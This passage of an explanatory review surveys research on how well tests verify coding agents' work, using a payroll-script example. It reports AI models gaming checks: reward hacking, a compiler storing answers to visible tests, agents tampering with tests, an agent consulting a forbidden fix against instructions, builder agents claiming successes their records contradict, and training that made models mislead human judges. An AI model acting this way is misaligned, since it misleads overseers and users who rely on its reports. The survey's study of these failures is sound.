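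They tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python while randomly falsifying its test results. The model improved when *s* − *q* was positive and got worse when it was negative. In theory, random errors slow training without changing the final result, but real training stops at some point. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi compiled from this experiment, the model scored 20.8 with accurate results. With *s* − *q* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes.

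Other studies in the survey support the general conclusion but show that models differ in how well they tolerate reversed rewards. One model trained on mathematics scored 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Another collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training method may have strengthened habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark's problems before. Either way, a higher benchmark score after training doesn't establish that the rewards were accurate.

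### Mistakes that always pass

The calculation changes if the tests consistently accept a particular mistake. Suppose 20% of a model's payroll scripts are right, 10% count overtime by the day and 70% have other faults. Every test uses five workdays of equal length, so the scripts that count overtime by the day always pass. The right scripts pass 95% of the time, perhaps because a few print the amount in an unexpected format, and the scripts with other faults pass 5% of the time. Averaged over all the wrong scripts, *q* is only 17%, so *s* − *q* is high, at 0.78.

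Now suppose that each round of training makes the model write each kind of script in proportion to how many of that kind passed in the round before:

| After round | Right | Daily overtime | Other faults | Pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 31% | 11% | 87% |
| 2 | 64% | 35% | 1% | 96% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 97% |
| 50 | 13% | 87% | 0% | 99% |

At first the training helps, because it removes the faults that the tests can catch. After that, the daily scripts have a small advantage over the right ones, so correctness falls while the pass rate continues to rise. If right scripts also passed every time, the ratio under this training rule would stay at two right scripts for every daily one. Real training doesn't follow the rule exactly, because making one kind of program more likely also affects similar programs.

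*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that, for this reason, neither the overall error rate nor Youden's *J* can predict the outcome when errors are systematic. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, because right answers still earned more reward.

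Weak tests don't always have this effect. In another study in the survey, researchers trained a model on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The weak tests raised the model's training reward by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the number of false passes didn't grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how common an error is than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

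A trained agent's remaining mistakes are therefore likely to be ones that its training tests tended to miss. If the user's tests resemble the training tests, they will probably miss the same mistakes. *q* would then be higher than experiments with planted faults suggest, though none of these studies measured this directly.

### Why the training record isn't enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the tests accepted wrong programs. The same programs could pass the same tests in two situations, one where every passing program is right and one where some are wrong. The rewards would be identical in both, so training would leave the same record, and no analysis of that record could tell them apart. This is the oracle problem again, and the remedy is again an outside source of correct answers.

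They demonstrated the remedy on a small language model trained to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. In a second version, an auditor revealed whether accepted answers were right, and training made the mistakes it found less likely. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% ended up right, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were audited.

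This was a toy task with one obvious shortcut, and the auditor never made a mistake. A partial audit may work less well when there are many kinds of mistakes, each rare, because it could miss most of them. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who can check only some of the work.

The survey covers several other remedies:

- In the study of short Python tasks, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false passes.
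- Strengthening the programs that grade tool-using agents reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without lowering the agents' success rate.
- In the arithmetic experiment, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger word.

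Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false passes during actual training, each on one task or a few models. Some models have also learned in training to tamper with the tests, so an agent should never be able to change the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable.

### Visible and hidden tests

Hidden tests are a practical way to measure how far a passing result overstates a program's quality. The overstatement is measured as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap for 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests cover each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows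 in another, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification requires everything the hidden tests check.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though none eliminated the gap. On tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, the gap was at most 21 percentage points, but it reached 100 points on some with more than 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it is a rough guide. A payroll script of a few hundred lines is well below the range of sizes studied.

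These four programs had very different kinds of gap:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stored the answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler from Carlini's experiment | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first two rows show how selection by test score can go wrong. The agent had already written a genuine compiler, but the search procedure kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it selected the useless one. Running the search longer didn't reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes increased them.

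Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but their own inspection found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together, as in the database. Combining features is also harder than implementing each one, so some gap would probably remain even if the agent had never seen the visible tests.

The last row concerns a compiler that wasn't built for this benchmark. It handled over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, and most of its failures were on invalid programs. For example, it accepted a program that passed three values to a function that takes two, which a C compiler should reject. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs.

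Adding combined features to the visible tests had mixed results. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the remaining gap is a single test. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

### Agents that build other agents

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied requests closer to a non-expert's. They asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each new agent, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and the researchers tested the result on six hidden cases. Of the 50 attempts to build a new agent, 11 ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

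Two examples can cover only a small part of a requirement, and the researchers chose hidden cases to test the rest. The low hidden scores therefore reflect missing features as well as overfitting to the examples. The tasks that asked for improvements to an existing agent distinguish these causes better, because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders' chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones, so most of the apparent improvement didn't carry over.

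A user who tried a few new inputs would have noticed many of the failures, even without knowing the right answers. When the researchers traced the newly built agents on the hidden cases, 58% of the runs failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. The builders' own reports were less dependable. In nine of 61 final reports on new or improved agents, the builder claimed a success that its records contradicted. No admission of partial failure was contradicted this way, so admissions deserve more trust than claims of success.

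Wang and colleagues also varied the conditions on two of the tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Visible examples | PDF translation, hidden score | Slide creation, hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

The first two examples helped a lot and the next two didn't, but there were so few attempts that the drop in the last row could be chance. When the builder was told to write more cases and run its agent from start to finish, the PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between attempts, and the slide score barely changed. In a separate run of all ten building tasks, each case was allowed 2.5 times as long, but the average scores were still far apart, at 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones.

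Asking an agent to look for its own shortcuts is also unreliable. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues include earlier experiments in which agents tried to speed up small pieces of code. Of the results, 78.5% improved the visible measure without improving the real one. That share fell to 59.1% when the agent reviewed its work after each apparent improvement, but on a second set of tasks, the same kind of review raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%.

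### Keeping some answers back

The payroll clerk can create hidden tests by giving the agent only some of the expected answers. With a year of old timesheets and pay slips, the clerk might give the agent January to June and keep July to December where it can't read them. If the script gets every week right in the first half of the year but several wrong in the second, the agent has probably fitted the script too closely to the weeks it saw, or the later months contain a case missing from the request.

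A hidden test loses some of its value once the agent learns the result. Even the limited failure report that Sion and April propose lets the agent write a special case for one week. If the clerk reports a mistake from July, July is no longer hidden, and the clerk needs to check the revised script against August. Once the months in that year run out, the clerk can use an earlier year. The clerk should also count how many scripts have failed, since a pass on the sixth month tried is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

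## Security, maintenance and speed

The clerk's tests compare only pay figures, so a script can get every held-back pay slip right and still save the pay file where anyone can open it.

A functional test checks that a program does what someone asked for. It usually runs the program once, on ordinary inputs and a small amount of data. Security also depends on inputs that only an attacker would choose, and on what the program lets other people do. Code that is hard to maintain causes trouble only when someone changes it, and a slow method may be noticeable only with more data. All three can be tested, but someone has to think of the requirement first, and a clerk who wants correct pay may not think of these requirements.

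### Working code that is insecure

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks. A framework is the software around a model that lets it use tools, or divides the work among several copies of it. Some tasks asked for a secure version of a short insecure program, and others for a repair to a known weakness in a real project. Of 1,030 usable runs, 170 produced code that passed the functional checks but was still insecure. The researchers sorted these cases by what had gone wrong:

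| Type | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the agent left out a necessary protection | 82 | 48.2% | It limited the length of a user's input, but still ran that input as part of a system command |
| Introduction: the agent added a new weakness | 52 | 30.6% | It wrote a password or secret key into the code |
| Inadequacy: the agent added a protection that doesn't fully work | 36 | 21.2% | It tried to keep users inside one folder with a text comparison that they could get around |

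The first example passed because the available tests used only harmless inputs. If a program puts a file name into a system command, a test with the name "june.csv" will pass. But an attacker could type a file name followed by a second command, and the computer might run that command too.

Every framework used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. The researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, so 170 out of 1,030 is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. Some frameworks included a reviewer agent, but it rarely noticed the weakness. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. The frameworks may have left the same weaknesses because they used the same model, but they were also given the same tasks and prompts.

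Benchmarks that test the same program for function and security give a better idea of how often working code is insecure. For *BaxBench* (2025), models wrote the server side of web applications, and researchers ran functional tests on the programs and then attacked them. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks.

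*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, which tests coding agents on features that human developers once wrote insecurely and later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Tests from before the fix check whether the feature works, and tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. The paper also cites reports of real applications with exposed access keys and faulty log-in systems, some of which attackers had already exploited.

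Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes. The table combines the original result with scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column shows the share of working solutions that failed the security tests.

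| Agent and model | Date | Works | Works and is secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

In April, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) concluded that agents were getting better at writing code that works but not at writing safe code. Later scores contradict the conclusion about safety. From March to September, the share of secure solutions more than tripled, while the share that worked barely changed. Still, more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions failed the security tests.

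These rates are probably higher than for ordinary code, because every task is one that a human developer got wrong the first time. But the security tests mainly cover the weakness that the developers later fixed, so a solution that passes could have a different weakness. Endor Labs also had to correct for cheating. In 163 of 200 tasks, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the developers' fix in the project's history, although it had been told not to.

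Haynes reports that Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each, but that the same run created about $7,800 worth of human review. He says the review is needed because nobody can tell which fixes are secure without reading all of them. The benchmark identified the secure fixes by running tests that other people had written after finding each weakness, and a newly written program has no such tests.

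### Scanners and simulated attacks

Two kinds of ready-made check can partly fill this gap. One is a security scanner, which searches a program's text for patterns known to be dangerous, without running it. Bai and colleagues used a Python scanner called Bandit and their own score, which rose when a program both accepted outside input and contained a risky operation. Together they flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks. The researchers read these patches and judged 82 of them, about a third, to be false alarms. In some, the risky pattern appeared only in test code, or another part of the program made it harmless.

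The warnings were not easy to judge either. A second researcher checked 35 of them and agreed with the first on 28. The study can't show how many weaknesses the scanner and score missed, because the researchers read only the flagged patches.

An attack-style test runs the program and tries to exploit it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could reach files outside the folder they were allowed to access. They placed a marker file outside that folder and requested it in several disguised ways. A program failed if it returned the marker file or wrote data outside its own folder.

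A test that runs an actual attack rarely gives a false alarm, because it reports a weakness only when the attack succeeds. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it rules out only the attacks someone tried. When one of their revised tests never found a weakness, Sun and colleagues deliberately added one to a program to check that the test would catch it.

Models can also search code for weaknesses. Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, tested 21 models on 141 confirmed weaknesses, and even the best missed nearly four in ten. Sinanan-Singh argues that a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which takes up perhaps an hour of a developer's time. That makes sense for a firm whose developers can dismiss a bad warning, but a clerk can't tell which warnings to dismiss.

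Users can also ask for secure code from the start. Sun and colleagues added one sentence to the request, telling the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. This substantially improved the web applications written by all three agents they tested, which used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Hints about specific weaknesses helped less with the older models in the SusVibes study. According to conference slides by Zhao, the hints raised the share of secure solutions by about 3 percentage points and lowered the share of working solutions by up to 7 points.

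Users may not need to know which weaknesses to mention. *BaxBench* includes a security reminder written to match its attacks, which real users could not write because they don't know what attacks to expect. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared this reminder with requirements drawn from a general security catalogue, in three runs of 28 applications each. The programs were about equally secure. If this holds up in larger trials, a clerk could get much of the benefit by giving the agent a list that experts have already written.

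### Weaknesses that spread

An agent that adds to a project also reads the existing code and may copy its weaknesses. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places in C and C++ projects where developers had once made a memory error, such as failing to check the size of some data. They removed the code at each place and asked agents to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary protection in one version and lacked it in the other.

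GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known weakness in 91% of its attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it wasn't. The average gap across five agents was 35.4 percentage points. With the one-sentence security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates rose to 100% and 68%, so the reminder helped but did not stop the copying. A program counted as successful if the project compiled and one known attack failed, so these results don't show that the new code did everything it should.

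The agents often recognised the problem if someone asked. Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether their own insecure programs contained any bugs, and the agents identified the weakness about 70% of the time. They seldom mentioned it unprompted. Across all five agents, the final report warned of the weakness in between 0% and 11.8% of cases. Asking is therefore worthwhile and takes no expertise. But the researchers asked only about insecure programs, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly report a weakness in secure code.

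If the first payroll script leaves its file open to everyone, a later script for bonuses may well do the same. The clerk should have the agent fix the first script before asking for the second.

### Building on an agent's code

Insecure patterns are only one way that existing code can make later code worse. The maintainers who rejected patches that passed the tests often objected to how the code was written, which suggests it might be harder to change later. Two experiments tested this by having agents continue from either human-written or agent-written code.

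Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a system called CodeThread for this comparison. They deleted the contents of some functions in real projects, had an agent write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted a further task, such as fixing a reported bug, once with the agent-written functions and once with the originals.

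Agents usually did worse on the agent-written version. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. On the same benchmark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 46.3% to 38.6%, while GPT-5 rose slightly, from 39.0% to 39.8%. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so some of the differences are due to chance. But in the 454 cases where an agent succeeded on only one version, that version was the human-written one 64% of the time.

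Common measures of code quality, such as length and complexity, mostly didn't explain the difference. The agent's changes to input checks or error handling were a better clue. For example, the original code might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version continued with an empty value. This resembles a swallowed exception, and the existing tests didn't detect it. However, a model that examined the failures on agent-written code traced only about a fifth of them to such changes.

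In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents over longer histories with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Five agent systems, each with two fairly small models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

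Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for all earlier tasks also had to pass. The table divides the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed any of those tests before the new task began:

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's code |
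|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Two thirds of the later tasks started from code that already failed an earlier test. The 1.9% is low partly because success required an agent to repair the old failure as well as complete the new task. But agents in this group also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. In one case, an agent wrote code that dropped the line endings from text. When its next task called for similar code, it reused the faulty method and failed again.

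Many of these failures were probably requests the agent never completed, rather than features it later broke. No system solved more than 53% of the first tasks. The tests were also hidden, so the agents couldn't have known they were failing them. In ordinary work, an agent could run the tests for every earlier request and fix a failure before building on it.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage of building on agent-written code comes mainly from failed tests, and that the code is otherwise as good a starting point as the developers'. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that the researchers selected the code that passed and did not repair a random sample of the code that failed, so the comparison can't show how much repairing the failures would help.

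It also doesn't rule out a drop like the one Patel and colleagues found, which averaged about 4 points on bug fixes. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that earlier changes had already solved, agents starting from their own passing code had a success rate on the new task 1.1 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 points lower to 1.6 points higher. A 4-point drop is only slightly outside that range. Starting from their own code may still make agents slightly less successful, even when that code passes every old test.

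In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers fixed the incompatibility for the whole file, whereas the agent changed only the places where it had occurred. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. When the developers later added code that relied on their broader fix, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests.

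The simplest and most useful precaution for the payroll clerk is to keep every regression test whose expected answer is still correct and to have the agent run them all after each change.

### When a timed run is enough

Speed is easier for a non-expert to check than security, because they can time the code and compare the result with a deadline. The clerk knows that the pay file has to reach the bank by Friday afternoon. But a script that runs quickly on a test timesheet can be far too slow on the firm's full records.

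Suppose the script looks for duplicate entries by comparing every row with every other row. With *n* rows, this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. At a million comparisons a second, the times for a firm with 30 employees are:

| Records | Rows | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 150 | 11,175 | 0.01 seconds |
| One year | 7,800 | 30 million | 30 seconds |
| Ten years | 78,000 | 3 billion | 51 minutes |

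Ten times as many rows take about 100 times as long. The clerk can discover this without reading the code by timing the script on six months of records and then on a year. If the time roughly doubles, it should keep growing in proportion to the size of the file. If it quadruples, the clerk should ask the agent for a faster method.

A timed run is an adequate oracle if it uses a similar computer and data as large and varied as the script will receive in use, and if the clerk also checks the output, since a script that skips half the rows will be fast. The time limit should come from what the user needs, such as ten minutes for the whole payroll, and leave some room for variation. If a script takes between 9.8 and 10.4 seconds across runs, a single 10.1-second run of a new version doesn't show that it is faster.

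The timing data should also be new to the agent. Otherwise the script could store the answers for a known file and look them up, as one compiler in *SpecBench* did.

Timing is less reliable for a program that many people use at once than for a script that one clerk runs once a week. A website may be fast for one visitor and fail with a thousand, or slow down over several weeks as it uses more memory. An attacker might find an unusual input that takes it hours to process. Someone has to foresee these conditions before a test can reproduce them.

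### What a standard check can cover

Experts can turn many of these requirements into checks that other people reuse. The user still has to supply some facts about the task:

| Requirement | Standard check | What the clerk must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right people can read the pay file | Try to open it from another account | Who may see it |
| The code contains no known dangerous patterns | Run a scanner | Nothing at first, but someone must judge the warnings |
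| Earlier features still work | Rerun all the old tests | Which expected answers should change with a new rule |
| The script is fast enough | Time it on a full year of records | The deadline and how much the firm may grow |

The exposed file is one of the easy cases. The clerk knows who may see other people's pay, but may not know that a file has settings for who can open it. A standard list of questions can include who should be able to open the file, and the clerk can then check the answer by trying to open it from a colleague's account.

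An expert is still necessary when the danger depends on circumstances that no list includes. In nine of Bai and colleagues' cases, whether the code was secure depended on how someone later installed it. The payroll script, for example, might save its file safely on the clerk's own computer until the firm starts copying that folder to a shared drive. The unchanged script would still pass every earlier check, so someone would have to realise that the move had made a new check necessary.

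## What people who cannot read code can judge

Recognising that the shared drive needs a new check depends on what the person in charge knows. When no program, test or proof can settle whether an output is right, a person has to decide. Barr and colleagues describe the human tester as the final source of such verdicts, because people may know expectations and norms that nobody has written down. They add that, on one philosophical view, the tester can't be wrong, because correctness is whatever the tester judges it to be. That view works for the layout of a payslip, which is right if the clerk and the staff like it, but not for the amount paid, which has to follow the firm's rule whatever the clerk thinks.

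Programming expertise and domain knowledge expose different mistakes. Suppose the clerk looks at payslips, while a programmer who has never seen the firm's overtime rule reads the code:

| Mistake | Clerk with the payslips | Programmer with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Blank-cell crash | Sees the error message | Sees which line fails |
| Whole-week overtime | Recognises $1,350 as far too much | Finds the calculation odd, but the firm might pay that way |
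| Daily overtime | Recognises $860 as wrong, if shown the uneven week | Sees that overtime starts after 8 hours a day, but can't say whether it should |
| Skipped rows | Recognises $720 as too little for 45 hours | Sees that the script passes over bad rows silently |
| Exposed file | Sees nothing wrong | Sees that anyone can open the file |

The programmer could describe the daily calculation exactly without knowing it is a mistake. The clerk knows the rule but has no way to notice the exposed file. Someone with neither kind of knowledge would probably notice only the crash.

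### Four steps to a verdict

To supervise the agent, the clerk has to state the request, choose cases to look at, recognise a wrong value and decide what to do about it.

A person's request and choice of test cases can fail for the same reason. A clerk who has only seen overtime calculated weekly may not specify that in the request or think to check a week with uneven hours.

Even with the right week on the screen, the clerk has to compare the pay with the hours. Employees who earn $20 an hour usually take home between $800 and $950, so a payslip for $1,350 stands out, but one for $860 looks normal. The clerk would have to add up the hours, get 40 and multiply by $20 to see that $860 is $60 too high. Mistakes that produce believable figures are therefore the hardest to catch at a glance, even for someone who knows the rule well.

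The last step can fail even when the others have gone well. The clerk may correct the one payslip by hand without fixing the script. Or the clerk may ask the agent about the $860 and learn that it includes six hours of overtime, two for each of the three long days. This explanation accurately describes what the script did, but a busy clerk could mistake it for a reason to accept the figure.

### Ticks and crosses in a spreadsheet

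Researchers studied the third step in spreadsheets long before coding agents existed. A spreadsheet formula is a small program, and many people who write formulas have never learned to program. *What you see is what you test* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 1998) introduced a method that lets these users test a spreadsheet while they work on it. A cell with an untested formula has a red border. When the user ticks a value as correct, the borders of that cell and the cells that feed into it turn from red towards blue. Later versions also let users mark a wrong value with a cross, and then shaded the cells most likely to contain the mistake.

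The border colours show how many of the links between cells the user's tests have covered, and a "Help Me Test" button suggests inputs for the rest. This helps users choose cases but, like other coverage measures, can't show that a formula follows the wrong rule.

The method also relies on the user to place the marks correctly. Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, recorded the marks of 20 university students without programming experience. The students tested and corrected a teacher's gradebook for 20 minutes and a payroll spreadsheet for 30. The researchers had put five faults into each spreadsheet, all mistakes that other users had made.

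| Spreadsheet | Ticks placed on wrong values | Crosses placed on correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradebook | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Payroll | 20.6% | 3.3% |

On the payroll spreadsheet, students put about one in five of their ticks (approvals) on wrong values, but only one in 30 of their crosses (rejections) on correct ones. These rates alone don't show what share of the wrong values the students missed, because that also depends on how many of their marks were ticks. They approved about a third of the wrong values they marked if 70% of the marks were ticks, and about two thirds if 90% were.

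Other experiments show the same pattern. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko et al., 2011) reports that between 5% and 23% of users' judgements were wrong across three studies, including a 2005 experiment by Phalgune and colleagues. In all three, people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one. This is probably because users have to notice something before they place a cross, but may place a tick just because nothing looked strange.

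A few wrong marks can seriously hinder debugging. When a user ticks a wrong value as correct, the software treats the faulty formula behind it as probably fine and directs the user elsewhere. *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging* (Ruthruff and Burnett, 2005) reports that only 4.3% of the marks in one study were wrong, but they affected how well 60% of the participants found faults. In a later study, nearly a quarter of the marks were wrong, and they affected 74% of the participants' attempts to find a fault.

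Ko and colleagues suggest that tools should give more weight to crosses, so that many ticks can't outweigh a few crosses. Phalgune and colleagues tested this and found that it significantly improved the tool's advice. The same weighting would suit a coding agent. The agent should investigate any payslip the clerk rejects, but it shouldn't turn one approved at a glance into a regression test until the clerk has worked out the figure. Otherwise, a careless tick on $860 would create a test that keeps the daily rule in place.

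The students knew less about payroll than a clerk does, and their spreadsheet also covered taxes and insurance, so a clerk checking simple overtime could do much better. But knowing the rule doesn't prevent overconfidence. The survey by Ko and colleagues found that spreadsheet users remain confident despite high error rates, and that seeing values immediately, with no sign of whether they are correct, makes them more confident. A coding agent that produces a tidy payslip a minute after each request may well have the same effect.

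### Confirming examples

The clerk needs domain knowledge to recognise $860 as wrong, but a computer can help find the week that exposes it. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe TiCoder, a tool in which a model writes several programs and several tests for the same request. The tool runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

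score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, asks whether it is right, and removes the programs that contradict the answer. A test scores highest when it splits the programs in half, because either answer then eliminates many of them.

Suppose a model writes five payroll scripts. Two are correct, two count overtime by the day, and one applies the overtime rate to the whole week.

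| Proposed test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 6-hour days pay $600 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Five 9-hour days pay $950 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Days of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours pay $800 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The tool would ask about the uneven week first. When the clerk confirms $800, both daily scripts drop out. Confirming $950 for the even week then removes the whole-week script, so the clerk has narrowed five scripts to the two correct ones by answering two questions about pay. If all five scripts had counted overtime by the day, however, they would all have failed the third test. Its score would have been 0, so the tool would not have asked about that week.

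Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 people, who were all programmers from industry or doctoral students. Each participant completed three short Python tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. The participant had up to 15 minutes to find it, with a different kind of help each time:

| Help | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
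|---|---|---|---|
| None: all five programs shown | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Say whether two proposed tests are right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the expected output for the same two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Participants made significantly better decisions when they confirmed tests, and they reported less effort. The improvement from supplying outputs and the differences in time could both have been due to chance.

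One test shows why supplying an answer is harder than checking one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. The input was 1, 2, 4, 6, so the answer was 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Their mistake eliminated every correct program, so they could still finish the task correctly only by saying that none of the remaining programs worked.

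Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed with 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, both proposed tests were wrong, and everyone asked to confirm or reject them rejected both. But those tests had fairly obvious mistakes, such as accepting a capital letter where the task required lowercase, and the mistake in a payslip for $860 is less obvious.

The clerk should therefore work out the pay before looking at the proposed figure, and recalculate it if the two differ. The clerk should also be able to answer "I don't know". Fakhoury and colleagues consider this option essential, because a guess can eliminate the right program.

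The study doesn't show how well confirmation would work for someone who can't read code. The two questions removed only one or two of the five programs, and the participants chose among the rest by reading or running them. A clerk would have to answer more questions, until the remaining scripts agreed on every week that matters. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced the person with the correct program, which never gives a wrong answer. Within five questions, the share of tasks for which the model's first suggestion was right rose by about 46 percentage points, averaged over two benchmarks and four models. That gain is closer to an upper limit than to what real users would achieve.

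### Wrong programs that persuade people

Evaluators can become less accurate when the model changes, even if they work the same way as before. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to win people's approval makes its mistakes harder to notice. In a pilot, people judging a program usually wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore trained a small model on contest problems and rewarded it whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests.

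Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could read the code and run any tests they liked. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
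| Judgements that were wrong, over all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazier. Nine of the ten made more mistakes than before. With so few people, the difference is only just statistically significant.

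Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program from the earlier version of the model passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with fewer separate named parts, so the students relied more on their tests.

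A clerk who cannot read code is in that position from the start, because the clerk can judge a payroll script only by testing it. The result is a reason not to test the script on the first few weeks that come to mind, since anyone would think of those weeks, including whoever wrote the tests used in training. A year of old pay slips is a better check, because nobody chose those weeks for being simple.

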